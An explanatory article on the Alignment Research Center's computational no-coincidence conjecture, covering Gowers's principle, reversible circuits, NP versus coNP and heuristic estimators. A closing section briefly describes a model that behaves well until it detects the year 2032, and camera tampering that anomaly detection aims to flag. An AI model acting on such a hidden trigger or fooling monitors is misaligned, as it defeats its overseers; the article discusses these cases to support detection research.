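# The computational no-coincidence conjecture: do surprising circuits always have short explanations?

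## Mathematical coincidences, heuristic reasons and circuits

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an open conjecture in theoretical computer science about whether surprising facts always have short explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that looks for ways to explain the behaviour of neural networks, formulated it in 2023 and published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture concerns circuits, which are fixed networks of elementary operations on bits. Suppose a circuit has a property so improbable that no circuit should be expected to have it by chance. The conjecture is, roughly, that a short text then exists which a fast checking program can use to find structure in the circuit that could account for the property, while for almost every random circuit the program rejects every text. The idea came from a question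 about how mathematicians form their opinions.

### Belief without proof

Mathematicians consider a statement settled only once it is proved, but they hold firm views on many unproved statements. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (*Annals of Mathematics and Philosophy*, 2023), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers examines where those views come from. Most mathematicians are extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Their belief in the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed, is weaker, and Gowers puts his own confidence at 90% or more. Such judgments help in the search for proofs, because mathematicians must repeatedly choose which intermediate claims to try to prove, and have to guess which are true.

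A number is normal if each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Mathematicians widely believe that π is normal, but nobody has even ruled out that every digit of π is a 0 or a 1 from some point on. Gowers defends the belief by arguing that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and that almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that shows clearly within the first million digits. Computers have now calculated 62.8 trillion digits without a sign of one.

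The Alignment Research Center asks readers to suppose that 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%. In a million random digits, the number of 3s has a standard deviation of 300, so a surplus of 10,000 would be 33 standard deviations above the expected count. Anyone who learned of such a surplus would expect it to have an explanation, perhaps short of a proof but good enough to make sense of the surplus. Gowers calls this expectation the no-coincidence principle, which holds that anything in mathematics that looks like an "outrageous coincidence" has a reason behind it.

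It sounds odd to ask how probable it is that π is normal, because π is a fixed number. The no-coincidence principle lets a mathematician ask instead how probable it is that there is an argument for a bias in its digits. That sounds less odd, since experience with similar numbers and arguments bears on the answer. Gowers adds that these arguments need not be rigorous.

Gowers's rough criterion is that an outcome calls for explanation when it was very unlikely under the probabilities one held beforehand and also has a very simple description. The six digits of π starting at the twentieth decimal place are 626433. The odds against exactly that run were a million to one, but it surprises nobody because it has no very simple description. A run of 000000 in the same place would have been surprising. Six 9s in a row occur within the first thousand digits, which Gowers finds surprising but not surprising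 enough to need a reason.

Some coincidences pass the test, and people tend to find a reason for those. The number e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Nothing obvious about e, π and √163 explains this. The reason, from advanced number theory, is that the number is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640320³ and 744 and whose remaining terms are all extremely small.

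Gowers qualifies the principle in ways that matter for making it exact. He restricts it to sufficiently natural statements and spends much of the paper on what "natural" might mean, eventually linking it to how far a statement avoids arbitrary constants. Whether an event counts as a coincidence depends on what the observer knows, so it stops being one once the observer learns the explanation. He also gives no justification for the principle beyond long experience that it works, which he finds "rather mysterious".

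### Chebyshev's bias

Number theory has a pattern that has been explained but not fully proved. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. By a classical theorem, the two kinds are equally common in the long run, in the sense that the ratio of their counts tends to 1. Pafnuty Chebyshev nevertheless remarked in a letter of 1853 that primes of the form 4n + 3 seem more plentiful than those of the form 4n + 1. Granville and Martin's *Prime Number Races* lists 13 primes of the form 4n + 3 and 11 of the form 4n + 1 up to 100, and 4,808 and 4,783 up to 100,000. The 4n + 1 primes first take the lead at 26,861, lose it almost at once, and do not regain it until 616,841. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that they regain it infinitely many times.

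The heuristic reason for the bias is that the square of every odd prime has the form 4n + 1. The methods that Bernhard Riemann introduced in 1859 lead to a count of the primes plus half the squares of primes, with smaller contributions from higher powers, and this combined count should divide evenly between the classes 4n + 1 and 4n + 3. Since these squares all fall in the first class, it should have fewer primes, by about half the number of primes up to √x, or roughly √x/ln x. At x = 10,000 this estimate gives 11 and the actual lead is 10; at 100,000 it gives 27 and the lead is 25. At 50,000 it gives 21 but the lead is 34, because the true difference swings around the estimate. The swings come from a sum of waves whose frequencies depend on the zeros of a relative of Riemann's zeta function.

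Proving Chebyshev's bias requires assumptions that nobody has proved. In 1994 Rubinstein and Sarnak showed that the 4n + 3 primes lead over the 4n + 1 primes about 99.59% of the time, on a logarithmic scale, where the stretch from 100 to 1,000 counts for as much as the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000. They assumed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and also that no linear equation with rational coefficients links the heights of the relevant zeros. Hayani (2025), in *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, removed the second assumption by changing the count. If each prime p contributes 1/√p instead of 1, the 4n + 3 primes up to x lead for almost every x, and the proof needs only the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *Euler Products at the Centre and Applications to Chebyshev's Bias* (2024) contains a closely related result under the same kind of hypothesis. For the plain count of primes,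 *The centre of mass of the primes* (2026) still stated Rubinstein and Sarnak's theorem with both assumptions.

### Proof, heuristic argument and induction

Another race among the primes helps distinguish the kinds of support a mathematical claim can have. Carl Friedrich Gauss estimated the number of primes up to x by an integral, Li(x), and his estimate is slightly too high in every count up to 10²² that Granville and Martin list. Littlewood proved that the true count nevertheless exceeds Li(x) at arbitrarily large values of x. Induction, which extends a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones, would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion. A proof is a derivation that, once checked, guarantees its conclusion, so numerical evidence cannot outweigh it.

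Littlewood's proof did not locate a crossing. In 1999 Bays and Hudson approximated the error in Gauss's estimate by a sum of waves, using a limited number of zeros, and conjectured that the first crossing comes near 1.3982 × 10³¹⁶, far beyond where a computer could count the primes. Their reasoning is a heuristic argument. It makes a claim plausible without proving it, and further information could overturn it.

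Heuristic arguments often improve by being overturned in this way. A crude model of the primes treats each whole number n as prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others, so it wrongly predicts that about half the primes are even. Once the model accounts for small divisors, it predicts very accurately how many ways a large even number can be written as the sum of two primes. Gowers considers this accuracy much stronger evidence for Goldbach's conjecture than the fact that the conjecture holds for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸.

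The imagined surplus of 3s in π shows the same difference between induction and the no-coincidence principle. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, someone reasoning by induction would expect 11% in the next million. Someone relying on the principle would expect the surplus to have a reason, which might imply that it continues or that it dies out. If the surplus continued forever for no reason, induction would have succeeded even though the principle failed.

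Some truths may also be evident from a heuristic argument but impossible to prove. Conway (2013), in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, studied a rule that sends an even number n to 3n/2 and an odd number n to the whole number nearest 3n/4. Starting from 8, it gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. If a large number is equally likely to be even or odd, each step multiplies it on average by √(3/2 × 3/4), about 1.06, so the sequence should grow without limit. The rule is one-to-one, so it can also be run backwards, and the numbers grow in that direction too. Conway followed both directions past 10⁴⁰⁰. He called the claim that the sequence never returns to 8 "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious". He expected it to be unprovable because there is a minute chance that some enormous number on the forward path equals one on the backward path, and he knew of no reason why this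 could not happen.

Conway also noted that the sequence through 82 drops by a factor of more than 75,000 over 227 steps in which the average predicts a large rise, and he conceded that this casts some doubt on the probabilistic reasoning. His example of the sequence through 8 counts against reading "reason" as "proof", but not against Gowers, since chance predicts that the sequence will keep growing and a return to 8 would be the coincidence.

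### Circuits that shuffle bit strings

Testing the no-coincidence principle requires objects for which "coincidence" has a definite probability and "reason" has a definite form. The Alignment Research Center chose Boolean circuits, partly because one can rewrite many mathematical propositions, including Goldbach's conjecture, as claims about circuits.

A Boolean circuit takes a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and passes them along wires through gates, each of which computes a simple function of a few bits. The circuit (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) has four gates and outputs 1 exactly when its two input bits differ. An AND gate loses information, since an output of 0 could come from the inputs 00, 01 or 10. A reversible gate preserves all the information in its input, because it has as many outputs as inputs and sends different inputs to different outputs. The usual example is the Toffoli gate,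 which takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third when the first two are both 1.

The Toffoli gate swaps 110 with 111 and leaves the other six three-bit strings unchanged. Each of the eight strings therefore appears exactly once as an output, so the gate is a permutation of those strings. It can still compute AND, because when the third input is 0, the third output is a AND b. There are 8! = 40,320 permutations of the eight strings, and each one is a reversible gate on three bits.

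A circuit made only of reversible gates is itself reversible. For example, a NOT gate on the third wire followed by the Toffoli gate flips the third bit of every string except 110 and 111, where the Toffoli gate undoes the flip. Every string still appears exactly once as an output. In general, a reversible circuit on m wires permutes the 2^m strings of m bits. A circuit on 300 wires may take only a few pages to write down. It runs quickly on any one string, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings, so running it on all of them is impossible.

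### Short certificates, NP and coNP

Computer scientists call an algorithm quick if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes is at most some polynomial in the length of its input. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers runs in polynomial time because it takes about n² steps. Searching through every string of n bits takes 2^n steps, which is not polynomial. For n = 100, long multiplication takes about 10,000 steps and the search takes about 10³⁰.

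For many questions, an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, the input 10 is a certificate that the four-gate circuit above can output 1, because one run of the circuit confirms it. The class NP consists of the yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates like this, short and checkable in polynomial time. The class coNP consists of the problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. One of these is the problem of whether a circuit outputs 1 on every input. For the circuit above the answer is no, and the input 11 is a certificate. With two input bits, one can show that a circuit always or never outputs 1 by listing all four cases, but with 300 input bits nobody knows a general way to show this in a short text.

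A few problems have short certificates for both yes and no answers, and Gowers uses factoring as his example. The number 8,051 has a factor between 1 and 90, since one division confirms that 83 divides it. It has no factor between 1 and 80, and the certificate is the factorisation 83 × 97 with a check that both numbers are prime, which a computer can do in polynomial time. If every true claim that a circuit never does something had a short certificate too, NP would equal coNP. Gowers calls that consequence extraordinary, and most complexity theorists think it is false. The improbable property in ARC's conjecture is also a claim that a circuit never does something, but the short text in the conjecture only has to give a possible reason for the property, without guaranteeing that it holds.

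The question matters to people who study neural networks because a network running on a computer is itself a large circuit. Its weights are strings of bits, and its additions and multiplications break down into gates. Training adjusts the weights until the network's loss, a measure of its error on the training data, is far lower than a random network's. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats that low loss as a surprising fact that should have an explanation. The training process accounts for how the weights were found, but not for how they produce accurate predictions, or whether a complete account of that could be kept to a manageable length. Some researchers who discussed this with ARC shared its belief that a full explanation must exist, and others did not. The belief was hard to argue about while it stayed informal, which is part of why ARC wrote down a conjecture that could turn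 out to be false.

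## The conjecture and how its wording was reached

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits on 3n wires, for any whole number n. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The first 2n bits of such an input can take any values.

When n is 1, the circuit has three wires and can be a single gate. The Toffoli gate sends 000 to 000, so it lacks property P. A NOT gate on the third wire turns every final 0 into a 1, so it has property P. Trying the four inputs that end in 0 confirms this. With 300 wires, 2^200 inputs end in 100 zeros, far too many to try.

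### The two clauses

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that reads a reversible circuit C on 3n wires together with an advice string π and either accepts or rejects, in such a way that:

1. For every circuit C with property P, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no advice string makes V accept.

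Either clause alone would be trivial to satisfy. A verifier that accepts everything satisfies the clause about circuits with property P, and a verifier that rejects everything satisfies the clause about random circuits. The difficulty is satisfying both with one algorithm that works for all n. The advice string only has to exist, and finding it may be very hard, as with certificates for NP problems.

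The conjecture allows no exceptions for circuits with property P, but it lets V wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) restates the conjecture in the same two parts and treats the 1% as an allowance for false positives, since far fewer than 1% of random circuits have property P.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also defines a distribution of random circuits, each with n² layers of n gates. Each layer assigns wires to gates at random, with every wire entering exactly one gate, and each gate is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 permutations of the three-bit strings. For n = 10 this gives 30 wires, 100 layers and 1,000 gates. ARC doubts that the exact distribution matters much, as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well.

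The choice of gates matters, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's post. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates sends the all-zeros input to the all-zeros output, so it can never have property P. If random circuits consisted only of Toffoli gates, V could run the circuit once, on the all-zeros input, and accept whenever the output did not end in n zeros. Every circuit with property P would pass and every random circuit would fail, so the conjecture would be trivially true. With all 40,320 gates available, almost every random circuit passes this test, so the test no longer works.

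ARC also thinks a stronger version of the conjecture is probably true, in which the advice string must have nearly linear length, meaning at most the size of the circuit times some power of the logarithm of that size. A circuit with 30 wires and 1,000 gates takes about 30,000 bits to write down, because each gate needs about 15 bits to specify its three wires and 16 to specify its permutation. A polynomial bound could allow an explanation as long as the cube of that, about 27 trillion bits. Under the stronger version, the explanation of a large circuit would not be much longer than the circuit.

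### How surprising property P is

To see why ARC regards property P as an outrageous coincidence, suppose that the circuit were a truly random permutation of the 2^(3n) strings. Of these, 2^(2n) end in n zeros. Each of them has a chance of 2^(−n) of going to an output that also ends in n zeros, so the expected number of such hits is 2^(2n) × 2^(−n) = 2^n. Treating the outputs as independent, the chance of no hit at all is

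(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

The approximation holds because (1 − 1/N)^N is close to 1/e when N is large. Here N is 2^n and the exponent 2^(2n) is N × N, so the result is approximately (1/e)^(2^n).

| n | Wires | Inputs ending in n zeros | Expected hits | Chance of none, e^(−2^n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 8 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ |
| 20 | 60 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 1,048,576 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵³⁹¹ |

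The formula is rough when n is small, because two inputs of a permutation cannot share an output and so the outputs are not quite independent. For n = 3, the formula gives 1 in 3,000, but an exact count of the permutations gives about 1 in 9,500. For large n, the formula is accurate enough for the argument.

An event with a one-in-a-million chance is no surprise if there are a billion places where it could happen. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, explains that ARC therefore chose property P to be so improbable that chance should not produce it in any circuit, rather than just in one random circuit. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill in ARC's 400 layers, so the expected number of circuits that have P by chance is below 10⁻³⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰. For n = 10, P is not improbable enough, because there are more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ circuits of the right shape and a chance of 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ would still leave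 an immense number with P. The argument works only when n is large enough, because 2^n eventually overtakes any polynomial.

The clause about circuits with property P covers circuits of every size, including some with exponentially many gates. Some of those should have P by luck, but they don't contradict the conjecture. Such luck can be expected only once a circuit has around 2^n gates, give or take a logarithmic factor. By then the number of inputs to check, 2^(2n), is roughly the square of the circuit's size, so V can try them all in polynomial time and needs no explanation.

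This count assumes that a random circuit behaves like a random permutation. ARC supports this with a conjecture that random reversible circuits with a depth of about n are pseudorandom permutations, meaning that no efficient test can tell them from truly random ones. In *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits*, He and O'Donnell (2024) trace it to Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff, who conjectured in 2005 that a composition of reversible gates is pseudorandom as soon as it looks random on any four inputs at once, up to an exponentially small error. He and O'Donnell proved that circuits with a depth of about n meet this condition even when every gate acts on neighbouring wires, so their circuits are pseudorandom if the 2005 conjecture is right. In *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, Gay, He and colleagues (2025) met the condition with even shallower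 circuits by arranging the wires in a two-dimensional grid. Gowers, whose principle ARC set out to make exact, had studied random circuits of this kind in 1996, partly to find out whether they were pseudorandom.

### A circuit with a plain reason

Even if random circuits are pseudorandom, the true chance of property P must be far higher than e^(−2^n). The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit made of 3n NOT gates, one on each wire. It flips every bit, so an input that ends in n zeros goes to an output that ends in n ones.

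ARC's distribution can produce this circuit. One layer consists of gates that each flip all three of their bits, and the remaining layers can consist of gates that change nothing. For n = 20, a random draw produces exactly this circuit with a probability of more than 10⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is tiny but exceeds 10⁻⁴⁵⁵³⁹¹ by a factor with more than 385,000 digits. So the circuits that have property P for a reason should vastly outnumber any that have it by chance, and ARC infers that a circuit with property P has some special structure that accounts for it.

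A simple rule lets a verifier recognise the structure in this example. The advice string names one of the last n wires, and V checks that each gate on that wire either always keeps the wire's bit or always flips it, whatever the other two wires carry, and that the number of flips is odd. If so, a 0 on that wire always comes out as a 1, and the circuit has property P. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 1,152 (1 in 35) treat a given wire in this way. For n = 3 the wire passes through nine gates, so the chance that a random circuit contains such a wire is less than one in 10¹³, far below the one per cent allowed.

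A complete verifier would need rules for every kind of structure that can produce property P, including kinds nobody has thought of. ARC believes there is a "formal language" for expressing them all, comparable to the formal languages in which logicians write proofs. The conjecture as worded is a little weaker than that belief, because a verifier could satisfy both clauses even if its advice strings couldn't naturally be read as descriptions of structure. ARC acknowledges this gap.

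### The drafts that failed

Hilton recounts that before turning to circuits, ARC stated a no-coincidence principle for graphs that contain far more triangles than expected in a random graph. That version was true, but for a reason that ARC found uninteresting. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt generalised it to longer polygons and to the permanent, a matrix quantity, but this did not change ARC's view. ARC concluded that it needed a richer setting.

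The first draft of the conjecture for circuits used ordinary Boolean circuits with n input bits and one output bit. The coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. If a random circuit behaved like a random function, the chance of this would be 2^(−2^n). The Alignment Research Center found two faults in this draft.

One fault is that ordinary random circuits do not behave like random functions. Gates such as AND lose information. In a circuit built in layers, each layer depends only on the one before it, so two inputs that produce the same bits on every wire of one layer also agree on all later layers. In a deep random circuit, more and more inputs tend to merge in this way until they all give the same output. Most circuits in some of the most natural distributions are therefore constant, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is unremarkable.

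The other fault would remain even if a better distribution fixed the merging. V could ignore the advice string, run the circuit on a few fixed inputs, and accept if every output was 1. A circuit that always outputs 1 would always pass. A random function would pass a test on seven inputs with probability 1/128, which is below 1%. The conjecture would then be true even though V used no explanation of the circuit's behavior.

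The next draft used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the circuit never outputs all zeros. This defeats the verifier that only samples, because a circuit without the property may output all zeros on only about one input in 2^n. For n = 100, finding such an input by trial would take around 10³⁰ runs. The final version kept the draft's numbers, with 2^(2n) inputs that each have a 2^(−n) chance of violating the property. But the draft still used ordinary circuits, which can send many inputs to the same output. A circuit that sends every input to the same string has the property unless that string is all zeros, so the supposed coincidence would be common.

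Reversible circuits solve the merging problem because a reversible gate never sends two inputs to the same output. But they must have as many output wires as input wires, so ARC could not simply use reversible circuits from 2n bits to n bits. Property P instead fixes the last n input bits at zero, which leaves 2n bits free, and considers only the last n output bits. This defines a function from 2n bits to n bits, and property P holds when that function never outputs all zeros.

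As far as ARC knows, this version avoids the faults of the earlier ones. It accepts that a clever verifier based on sampling might still make the conjecture trivially true. ARC would then want to change the wording again, because it mainly cares about the informal claim. It also thinks the conjecture as worded is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons. Anyone who proved it would therefore need to check how the verifier worked before treating the result as support for Gowers's principle.

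### Why 99% and not 100%

The one per cent allowance separates the conjecture from the claim that NP equals coNP. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is a problem in coNP, because a "no" answer has a short certificate, namely one input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. The Alignment Research Center also shows that the problem is coNP-hard, meaning that one can quickly translate every problem in coNP into it.

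The proof starts from a standard coNP-hard problem. Let D be an ordinary circuit with n input bits and one output bit, and call D satisfiable if it outputs 1 on at least one input. Deciding whether D is unsatisfiable is coNP-hard. ARC turns D into a map C′ on 3n bits. Write the input as three blocks x, y and z of n bits each, and let z̄ stand for z with every bit flipped. Then:

- C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if D(x) = 1;
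- C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z̄) if D(x) = 0.

The map is reversible because x passes through unchanged, so D(x) can be recomputed from the output and the flip undone. For property P, only the inputs with z = 00…0 matter. If D(x) = 1, the output still ends in n zeros, and if D(x) = 0, it ends in n ones. So some input ending in n zeros goes to an output ending in n zeros exactly when some x makes D output 1, and **C′ has property P if and only if D is unsatisfiable**. ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" here by mistake. "Unsatisfiable" follows from ARC's own definitions, and the coNP-hardness ARC claims also requires it, since satisfiability is the standard hard problem for NP.

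It remains to build a suitable circuit from three-bit gates, which need somewhere to write intermediate results. The last block can serve as scratch paper, since it starts at zero on every input that matters. Suppose that D has at most n − 1 gates, each with one or two inputs; if it has more, one can add input bits that D ignores until n is large enough. The construction has three steps:

1. For each gate of D in turn, one reversible gate writes that gate's result on a fresh wire of the last block, just as a Toffoli gate writes a AND b on a wire that held 0.
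2. One more gate flips the final wire if the result of D is 0.
3. The gates of step 1 run again in reverse order, which returns the scratch wires to zero.

The last block ends as 00…0 if D(x) = 1 and as 00…01 if D(x) = 0. On inputs with a different last block, this circuit differs from C′, but those inputs do not affect property P. The whole circuit uses at most 2n − 1 gates. If D is the four-gate circuit that outputs 1 when its two bits differ, the input 10 satisfies it, so the reversible circuit built from it lacks property P. If D computes "a AND NOT a", no input satisfies it, so the reversible circuit has property P.

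Now suppose that V rejected every advice string for every random circuit without property P. The circuits just built are among those that ARC's distribution can produce, because 2n − 1 is never more than n², and gates that change nothing can fill the rest of the n² layers. For these circuits, V would accept some advice string exactly when D was unsatisfiable. Unsatisfiability, and hence every problem in coNP, would then have short certificates, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, then property P has short certificates and such a verifier exists. With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture is therefore equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC believes that the two classes differ and regards its conjecture as much weaker than their equality, but how much weaker it is remains in dispute.

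That equivalence requires a small change to the wording. A few random circuits have property P, and V must accept an advice string for each of them, so the clause about random circuits could never hold for 100% of them. It can fail even at 99%. For n = 1, ARC's random circuit is a single gate, and 576 of the 40,320 gates (1.4%) have property P. V must accept all of these, which exceeds the 1% the clause allows even if V accepts no circuit without property P.

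The repair is to count only random circuits for which property P is false. An Alignment Forum post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, states this version in full and calls it the weak conjecture, because the original implies it. If a fraction p of random circuits has property P, the original lets V wrongly accept at most 1% − p of all circuits, which is less than 1% of the circuits without the property. An undated set of notes entitled *refuting NCP* makes the same repair but puts the n zeros at the start of the string, which only relabels the wires.

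Hilton accepts either wording. They are equivalent if the fraction of random circuits with property P tends to zero as n grows, which he thinks very likely. If it did not, he says, property P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would probably have to abandon the conjecture. Another reader raised a contrived distribution in which exactly 1% of circuits have property P. Under the original wording, V could then not accept any circuit without P, and finding such a V would be as hard as proving NP = coNP. ARC replied that it cares about natural distributions, in which it expects the property to be exponentially rare.

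The argument doesn't depend on the 99% figure. ARC chose it as a convenient way to state a bold claim, without working out how the advice length or V's running time should grow as the permitted error rate shrinks. ARC suspects that the conjecture also holds when V may err on only an exponentially small fraction of circuits.

### What acceptance does not establish

V may accept an advice string for a circuit that lacks property P. The Alignment Research Center argues that this is inevitable and gives the example of a circuit that does nothing with its first n wires and acts on the other 2n with no discernible structure.

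The first n bits of the input have no effect on the last n bits of the output. Among inputs that end in n zeros, only the middle n bits can affect whether the output also ends in n zeros, so there are 2^n cases to consider instead of 2^(2n). Each case has a 2^(−n) chance of producing such an output, so the expected number that do is 1. Property P holds if none do, which has a probability of about (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^n), close to 1/e, or 37%. Property P is therefore no longer a coincidence in such circuits.

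V must accept some advice string for each circuit in that 37%. But the circuits that have the property differ from those that lack it only in how 2^n structureless cases turned out, and there is no reason to expect a short text that certifies this. V therefore has to accept based on the observation that the circuit leaves its first n wires unchanged. That observation also holds for the other 63%, so V wrongly accepts them too. This argument assumes that no short certificate exists. If NP equalled coNP, V could avoid every such mistake.

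V can wrongly accept every circuit of this type and still reject 99% of random circuits, because such circuits hardly ever turn up in a random draw. A random gate has a 1 in 70 chance of leaving a given wire's bit unchanged. For n = 3, the chance that all nine gates on one particular wire do so is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the example needs three such wires.

An advice string is therefore a heuristic argument. It points to a feature of the circuit that would make property P unsurprising, which is compelling evidence that the circuit might have P. The one per cent allowance limits how often V accepts random circuits, but not how often V is wrong about circuits that share some unusual feature. In this example, V is wrong about such circuits more often than it is right.

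### Whether anyone could prove the conjecture

ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC (the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms with the axiom of choice, the standard foundation for mathematical proof), meaning that ZFC neither proves nor refutes it. If ZFC proves no falsehoods about arithmetic, it cannot refute a true conjecture, so ARC is in effect claiming that ZFC probably cannot prove this one even if it is true.

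The obstacle to a proof is the clause about every circuit with property P. A proof for any proposed verifier would have to rule out that, for some enormous n, a circuit has property P by luck alone and contains no structure that the verifier recognises. The count above makes such a circuit extremely improbable but does not prove that none exists. Conway gave the same reason for expecting that nobody can prove his sequence through 8 never returns to 8. The Alignment Research Center still considers it realistic to find a specific verifier that probably satisfies both clauses, even if nobody could ever prove that it does.

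*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that refuting the conjecture would also prove that NP differs from coNP, because if the two were equal, a verifier that is never fooled would exist and the repaired conjecture would be true. It would also settle the best-known open question in computer science by showing that P differs from NP.

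## What the Alignment Research Center wants the conjecture for

The verifier in the conjecture gives a yes-or-no answer about one property of one kind of circuit. ARC's research programme needs a more general algorithm that takes any circuit or neural network, together with arguments about its structure, and returns a number, such as the network's average loss or its chance of doing something disastrous. ARC had been looking for such an algorithm for more than two years when it published the conjecture.

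### Heuristic estimators

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls this kind of algorithm a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical expression and a set of heuristic arguments, and returns a best guess at the expression's value, or a probability if the expression is a claim. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof or disproof, but a heuristic estimator always returns a guess, even when it receives no arguments. It accepts a set of arguments because people may find reasons both to believe and to doubt a claim, and the guess should reflect both.

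The Alignment Research Center starts from the presumption of independence, which says that someone who knows nothing about how two events relate should estimate the chance that both happen by multiplying their probabilities. The four-gate circuit (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), where a and b are fair coin flips, shows how this works and how it goes wrong.

- a OR b equals 1 with probability 3/4.
- a AND b equals 1 with probability 1/4, so NOT (a AND b) equals 1 with probability 3/4.
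- If the two wires entering the last gate were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16.

The presumption of independence fails here because both wires depend on the same two inputs. A heuristic argument can use the fact that a OR b equals 1 whenever a AND b does. The circuit therefore outputs 1 with probability 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and an estimator given this argument should change its estimate from 9/16 to 1/2. The correction, −1/16, is the covariance of the two wires, a measure of how they vary together. For the circuit "a AND NOT a", the same kind of correction changes the estimate from 1/4 to 0.

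In circuits this small, the correction amounts to a proof, but most problems can't be settled with that certainty. The crude model of the primes, which treats each number as prime independently of the others, predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N, and infinitely many overall. It also predicts infinitely many pairs x and x + 1, which is wrong because one of them is always even. For x and x + 2, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, but without a proof nobody can rule out a further correction that changes it completely. The probability an estimator returns accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that everyone has overlooked a connection.

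Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, it should respect proofs, and irrelevant arguments should not change it. Simple candidates, such as the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds, fail. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint estimate is then 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The products always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because two overlooked correlations can cancel, and pointing out only one of them would make a good estimate worse.

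Later work refined the list. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has a chapter on such estimates, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The same paper restated Gowers's principle in these terms, as the claim that for every mathematical expression, the estimator can be given a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. ARC needs the principle because if some circuits behaved surprisingly for no reason, no argument could correct the default guess about them, and even the best possible estimator would stay wrong.

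### Anomalies and rare disasters

ARC names two uses for estimators of this kind. One is tail-risk estimation, which means working out the probability of an event too rare to turn up in testing. In a talk, Jacob Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton (2025) argued in *Low probability estimation* that a change in the inputs can make such failures much more likely, so their rarity in testing is little reassurance.

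The Alignment Research Center's 2025 progress report *Competing with sampling* describes how a developer could use the estimate. The developer builds a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One process then searches for the kinds of input that produce the most catastrophes, while training adjusts the model to produce fewer. Both steps require an estimate of how often catastrophes occur, and random trials are a very slow way to get one. Suppose the detector fires only when three conditions all hold, each holds once in a million runs, and an analysis of the model shows them to be independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by trial would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each condition separately takes about 3 million in total.

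Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to identify when a model produces a normal-looking result for an abnormal reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The cameras could show the diamond because it is still there or because someone has tampered with them. ARC hopes to explain why the cameras show the diamond in trustworthy cases, then flag any new case where that explanation no longer accounts for the picture. In an interview with Filan (2023), the ARC researcher Mark Xu connected this idea to the 2022 paper, since a mathematical account of heuristic arguments might provide a definition of "abnormal reason".

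In both uses an algorithm reads the explanation, so the explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to follow. ARC prefers this to relying on human understanding because it thinks the structures responsible for dangerous behavior may not make sense to people. Most interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally, aims instead for a partial explanation that people can understand.

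Anomaly detection has made less progress than tail-risk estimation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture and that ARC has mostly put it on hold. Outside ARC, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found that some detectors worked very well on some tasks but that none worked across all models and tasks.

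### Surprise accounting

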